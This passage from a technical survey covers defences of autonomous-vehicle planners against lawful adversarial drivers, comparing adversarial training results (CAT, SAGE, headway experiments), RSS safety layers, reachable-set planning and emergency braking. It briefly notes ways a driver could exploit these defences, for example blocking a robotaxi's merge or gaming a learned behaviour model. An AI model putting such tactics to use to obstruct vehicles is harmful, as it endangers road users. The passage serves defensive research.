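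Courts accept repetition as evidence of intent, within limits. The US Federal Rules of Evidence bar evidence of other acts to show bad character, but allow it to show intent or the absence of an accident. An English court applied similar reasoning in 1915, when it tried George Joseph Smith for drowning a woman in her bath after marrying her. It let the jury hear that two women he married later had died the same way.

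For robotaxis, this approach has to allow for coincidence. Suppose each of a million drivers is involved in a robotaxi's emergency stop once every ten years on average, entirely by chance. In any one year, about four drivers would be involved in four or more such stops. It would be very unlikely for any of the million to be involved in six or more.

But some people meet robotaxis far more often. Among 1,000 drivers who work near a depot and average two such stops a year, about 17 would have at least six by chance. An investigator has to compare a suspect with drivers who spend as much time around the same vehicles.

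Robotaxis record the surrounding traffic, often including number plates, so an encounter can leave evidence even if nobody crashes. This gives operators an advantage over insurers. But an attacker who only wants to stop the vehicle files no claim, so there may be no payment to trace and no accomplice to testify. If the attacker uses a different hired car each time, the operator may also be unable to link the encounters. It would then have to judge the 50 encounters in the earlier example separately, each with a margin of at most 10 points.

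## Making planners withstand lawful attacks

An ego vehicle still has to avoid a car after a detector flags it as suspicious, and a rule monitor may not flag an attacker that obeys the rules. The ego vehicle therefore has to cope with real, lawful motion chosen to cause trouble. Developers can train the planner, or the prediction module that feeds it, on such motion in advance. They can also add safeguards that act while the vehicle is driving.

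### Cleaning up what the prediction module receives

Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried smoothing trajectories before the prediction model used them, because their attacks made the attacker's acceleration change unusually often. Smoothing every trajectory cut the prediction error under attack by 13% but raised it in ordinary traffic by 28%, because the model had learned from unsmoothed data.

Smoothing only the trajectories that a detector flagged reduced error under attack by 12% but raised error in ordinary traffic by 6%. The detector caught 88% of attacks and wrongly flagged 27% of ordinary trajectories.

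Retraining worked better. Zhang and colleagues added random alterations to the training trajectories and smoothed the data in both training and use. This cut the error under attack by 26% but raised the error in ordinary traffic by 11%. The attacks had more than tripled the average error on the same dataset, so most of the damage remained. In the example of the lane change that never happened, the ego vehicle would now brake at 6 m/s² instead of 12, which is still hard and unnecessary.

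### Training the prediction module on attacks

Adversarial training goes further by using the attacks themselves as training examples. Zhang and colleagues had decided against it because it is expensive and tends to protect only against the kind of attack used in training. Cao and colleagues tried it on AgentFormer, with their own drivable attacks and with those of the earlier search, some of which no car could drive. The table gives the miss rate, the share of forecasts that end up too far from the car's real path:

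| Attacks used in training | Ordinary traffic | Cao and colleagues' attacks | Earlier search's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 44.0% | 34.3% |
| Earlier search | 37.8% | 42.2% | 40.7% |
| Cao and colleagues | 35.1% | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Training on the drivable attacks gave better results in every column than training on the other attacks. But it helped only against the attacks used in training. Against attacks from the earlier search, the retrained model did slightly worse than the original.

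The miss rate in ordinary traffic also rose by 6.9 percentage points. It fell by 7.6 points under attack, so the average miss rate would improve only if nearly half of all encounters were attacks. A miss under attack may do more harm than an ordinary one, but probably not by enough to justify this trade on a normal road. Cao and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

### Generate, train, generate again

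A planner trained on a fixed set of attacks may learn to handle only those. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, therefore generated new attacks throughout training. CAT trains a driving policy by reinforcement learning on scenes from Waymo's recordings:

1. It picks a recorded scene, and a prediction model proposes 32 paths for one opposing car, each with a probability.
2. It compares these paths with the policy's last five drives through the same scene. Each path's score is its probability multiplied by an estimate of how likely it is to cause a crash.
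3. The opposing car follows the path with the highest score, and the policy drives the ego vehicle through the scene.
4. The policy learns from the result, with a reward for progress and a penalty for a collision. CAT stores the new drive, so the next attack in this scene targets the improved policy.

The paper calls this process closed-loop, but the attacker doesn't react during a drive. It adapts only between drives.

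Repeated generation has to be fast. CAT took about 3 seconds per scene, compared with about 153 seconds for STRIVE. For 10,000 scenes, that is roughly 9 hours instead of 18 days.

The researchers trained on 400 scenes and tested on 100 others. Route completion is how much of its route the ego vehicle covered:

| Training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Route completion, recorded traffic | Crashes, CAT attacks | Route completion, CAT attacks |
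|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Scripted attacks | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| CAT attacks generated once, in advance | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| CAT attacks regenerated during training | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

Regenerating the attacks gave the lowest crash rates, with almost no loss of performance in recorded traffic. The scripted attacks, which overwrote recorded paths according to fixed instructions, also reduced crashes, but they made the policy so cautious that it covered about 10 percentage points less of its route.

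Even the best of these policies crashed in 13% of ordinary scenes, far more often than vehicles on real roads do. Replayed cars don't react to the ego vehicle, which may account for some of those crashes. The attacks in the test also came from CAT, so the table does not show how the policy would handle a different attacker.

### Attacks from a different generator

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, tested policies on one another's attacks. Their generator, SAGE, learns to prefer paths that stay on the road and don't cross solid lines, and among those it balances danger against realism. The last column gives the average speed in SAGE's attack scenes:

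| Training | Crashes, CAT attacks | Crashes, scripted attacks | Crashes, SAGE attacks | Speed relative to no attack training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 45.4% | 46.1% | 44% | – |
| CAT | 29.8% | 38.9% | 37% | −22% |
| Scripted | 34.8% | 29.3% | 33% | −32% |
| SAGE | 30.7% | 33.4% | 31% | +2% |

Each policy did best, or nearly best, on the attacks it had trained on. CAT training prevented about 16 crashes per 100 scenes against CAT attacks but only 7 against scripted ones. Gains carry over to new attackers, but testing a policy against the generator it trained on overstates them. SAGE's policy was a close second against the attacks from each of the other two generators, and it was the only attack-trained policy that did not slow down.

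CAT's loss of speed here is hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which the CAT policy kept its route completion in recorded traffic. But the speeds here come from attack scenes, where a cautious driver has more reason to slow down, so both results may be right.

### The response that the planner imitates

Planners that learn by imitation need a response to copy for each training attack. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng and colleagues showed that this response can matter more than the attack generator. They fine-tuned the published Diffusion Planner on its original training data plus a one-ninth share of generated motorway scenes with cut-ins and braking lead cars.

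The researchers varied the *time headway*, the gap to the car ahead divided by the ego vehicle's speed. At 20 m/s, a headway of 1.5 s is a gap of 30 m. In one training set, the ego vehicle made the smallest change that avoided the attacker. In another, it faced nearly the same attacks but had to keep a headway of 1.5 s, starting 0.2 s after the attack became visible. For comparison, they generated attacks with the tuned weighted sum and changed the headway in its safety term from 1 s to 1.5 s.

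A failure is a crash that was the planner's fault or a departure from the road. The last column shows how the distance covered in unattacked versions of the test scenes changed, in percentage points of the recorded driver's distance:

| Added training scenes | Typical headway in the response | Failures, their attacks | Failures, weighted-sum attacks | Progress without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
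| None | – | 36.8% | 55.3% | – |
| Same scenes without attacks | – | 40.5% | 57.7% | +1.3 |
| Their attacks, smallest response | 0.84 s | 34.0% | 53.4% | −1.1 |
| Their attacks, 1.5 s headway | 1.51 s | 26.7% | 46.5% | −3.7 |
| Weighted sum, 1 s headway | 1.25 s | 28.2% | 47.4% | −2.6 |
| Weighted sum, 1.5 s headway | 1.63 s | 21.7% | 42.5% | −4.5 |

Raising the headway reduced failures on Zeng and colleagues' own attacks by about 7 points with either generator, but it reduced progress in both cases. With the weighted sum's scenes, the planner also drove slightly slower before any attack began, because the safety term applies from the start of each scene and the planner learns to be cautious in advance.

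The test scenes included only attacks on which the original planner or the planner with no added scenes failed or nearly failed. This exaggerates the gain over the first row but not the differences between the attack-trained planners. The gains held on attacks from a second generator, but both generators produced the same two manoeuvres on motorways, so the experiment did not test a car turning across the ego vehicle's path.

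The more cautious 1.5 s headway also lowered the failure rate without an attack, from 5.4% to 1.8%. On 60 ordinary recordings from nuPlan, progress changed by at most one point and the failure rate did not change.

### Whether training attacks should obey the law

The argument for constraints is that a planner can't learn from a situation in which every action ends in a crash. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) explains that the penalty is then the same whatever the policy does. Training provides no signal towards a better manoeuvre and may make the policy overcautious everywhere. Traffic rules remove some of these situations, such as a car swerving into the ego vehicle's side.

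The argument against training planners only with lawful cars is that real drivers break rules, as most drivers in the German motorway recordings did. A planner trained this way could learn that cars always stop at red lights, and Autoware.Universe has already crashed in simulation with a car that ran a red light.

Lawful attacks are also not always avoidable, since the attacker may leave the ego vehicle no escape. Mei and colleagues make a similar point about plausible attackers. Training needs attacks that a good driver could avoid, whether or not they are legal. The law matters more when a tester has to decide whose fault a crash was.

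To test whether planners learn more from avoidable attacks, Mei and colleagues adjusted CAT's path generator to prefer attacks that an expert driver could survive, then compared it with the original. With the adjusted version, the crash rate fell from 16.0% to 14.8% in normal traffic and from 35.8% to 33.3% under attack. The first difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, and the second only slightly exceeds it. Training also took 27% fewer steps to bring the crash rate in normal traffic below 16%.

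A larger gain was unlikely, because the expert could already survive 96% of the original attacks. CAT takes its attack paths from a model of real traffic, so few of them are impossible to survive. The expert also knew every other car's future path, so 96% is a generous estimate for a planner without that knowledge.

SAGE comes closer to testing lawful attackers. Its attackers crossed lane lines far less than CAT's, though they did not have to respect speed limits or right of way. Its policy was faster and, under most attacks, safer, but part of the improvement may have come from gradually increasing the danger and frequency of attacks during training.

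By contrast, Zeng and colleagues found that failures fell further, from 26.7% to 24.2%, when they required lead cars to brake harder, to a standstill. The German formulas would forbid such braking on an open road. Harsh attacks can therefore be useful for training if the ego vehicle can still escape.

None of these experiments varied only whether the attacker had to follow traffic rules. A direct test would train two planners with the same generator, giving the attacker a list of rules in one case and not in the other, and then run both planners against both kinds of attacker.

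Training also can't fix faults that never arise during training. Policies trained on exact positions from a simulator never encounter the blocked views and perception errors behind 23 of Acero's 28 groups of attacks.

### A safety layer that checks the planner

A safety layer checks each command from the planner and overrides it when necessary. With RSS, the layer continuously calculates the required distance and brakes if the actual gap is too short. It uses measured positions and speeds, so a false forecast of a lane change doesn't trigger braking.

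The layer can add braking but can't cancel braking the planner has already commanded, so it protects against crashes but not against attacks that make the planner stop unnecessarily.

In the earlier example of a cut-in 25 m ahead at 20 m/s, the RSS distance was 40.4 m. The layer would make the ego vehicle drop back about 15 m, a delay of 0.8 s. Even one such cut-in a minute would delay it by less than a minute per hour of driving.

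RSS restricts merging much more. To enter a lane at the speed of its traffic, the ego vehicle needs 40.4 m both in front and behind, plus about 5 m for itself, or 86 m in total. If the gaps in that lane average 60 m and vary at random, only about 24% are long enough. With the 7 m from the German motorway formula on each side, 73% would be long enough. Under RSS, a car could block the merge by following the next one at 80 m, twice the two-second distance, and a witness would notice nothing unusual.

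### Planning for everything others could do

A planner can calculate the reachable set of each nearby car and avoid all of it, instead of checking one gap. It also keeps a *fail-safe trajectory*, usually a stop, that stays clear of every reachable set. If it can't find a new safe plan, it follows the fail-safe trajectory.

The set of positions another car could reach grows quickly. A car that can brake or accelerate at 8 m/s² may be up to 16 m ahead of or behind its expected position after 2 seconds. If it can also accelerate sideways at 2 m/s², it may be up to 4 m to the side, which is more than a lane's width. A planner that allows for all these positions can hardly drive beside another car.

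One remedy is for the planner to account only for lawful behaviour, using a region such as the one Kochdumper and Bak calculate. In principle, this suits rule-respecting attacks best. If the planner and the attacker use the same formulas, and the planner models both cars accurately, no lawful attack can cause a crash as long as a fail-safe trajectory exists.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on the traffic-rule formulas. At 20 m/s, the German motorway formula lets a car cut in 7 m ahead. If that car then has a good reason to brake at 10.5 m/s², an ego vehicle that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 8 m/s² needs a 16 m gap to avoid a collision. To stay safe, it would have to avoid any position where another car could lawfully cut in closer than that. The guarantee also doesn't cover drivers who break the law.

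Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, shrink the reachable sets by learning how each driver behaves. Their planner records another car's accelerations, fits an ellipse around them and assumes that future accelerations will stay within it. If one falls outside, the planner enlarges the ellipse. It optimises an efficient plan together with a contingency plan that avoids the resulting reachable sets. Yang and colleagues report better efficiency and comfort in simulations and real-world experiments.

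An attacker could exploit this learning by driving gently at first, then braking hard while the ellipse is still small. The planner can guard against that by starting with an ellipse that includes the hardest possible manoeuvres, but because the ellipse never shrinks, it would then always plan for the worst case. An attacker could also drive erratically early on to make the ego vehicle keep its distance.

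### Emergency braking as a backstop

Automatic emergency braking would have prevented a collision in many generated attacks. Zeng and colleagues took 284 valid cut-in and braking scenes and had the ego vehicle do nothing until 0.6 s after the attack became visible, then brake in its lane. The vehicle avoided a collision in every scene and never needed to brake harder than 2 m/s². In a separate test on avoidable cut-in and braking attacks, which also included some turning and crossing scenes, the learned planners still failed in 6% to 18% of cases.

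The check had the advantage of being given the attack's start time. An emergency brake instead has to detect danger using a threshold, such as a time to collision below 2 s, which kept Autoware from crashing in the U-turn tests of Tran and colleagues. A higher threshold triggers braking earlier but also for more harmless cars, and each false alarm exposes the ego vehicle to a crash from behind.

### What each margin costs

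Every defence that makes the ego vehicle leave more room also gives other people more ways to delay it. The headway experiment is the clearest measurement of this tradeoff. With the same generator, failures under attack fell by 7.3 points, while progress in ordinary traffic fell by 2.6. The tradeoff was much worse with the scripted attacks in the CAT study, where crashes in recorded traffic fell by 4.3 points and route completion fell by 10.5.

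A planner's progress in ordinary traffic shows how much its safety margins slow it down, but not what happens when an attacker exploits them, as PlanFuzz did with the buffers around roadside boxes. The CAT, SAGE and headway experiments scored attacks mainly by crashes. A planner that learned to stop too readily would therefore lose some progress in those tests, but no attacker would be trying to make it stop.

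*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a planner against an attacker that tries to lower the ego vehicle's reward, which can fall without a crash. In one published example, the attacker cuts across the ego vehicle's path and halts its progress. This training penalises the planner for failing to make progress as well as for crashing, so it could teach the planner to get past an obstruction safely.
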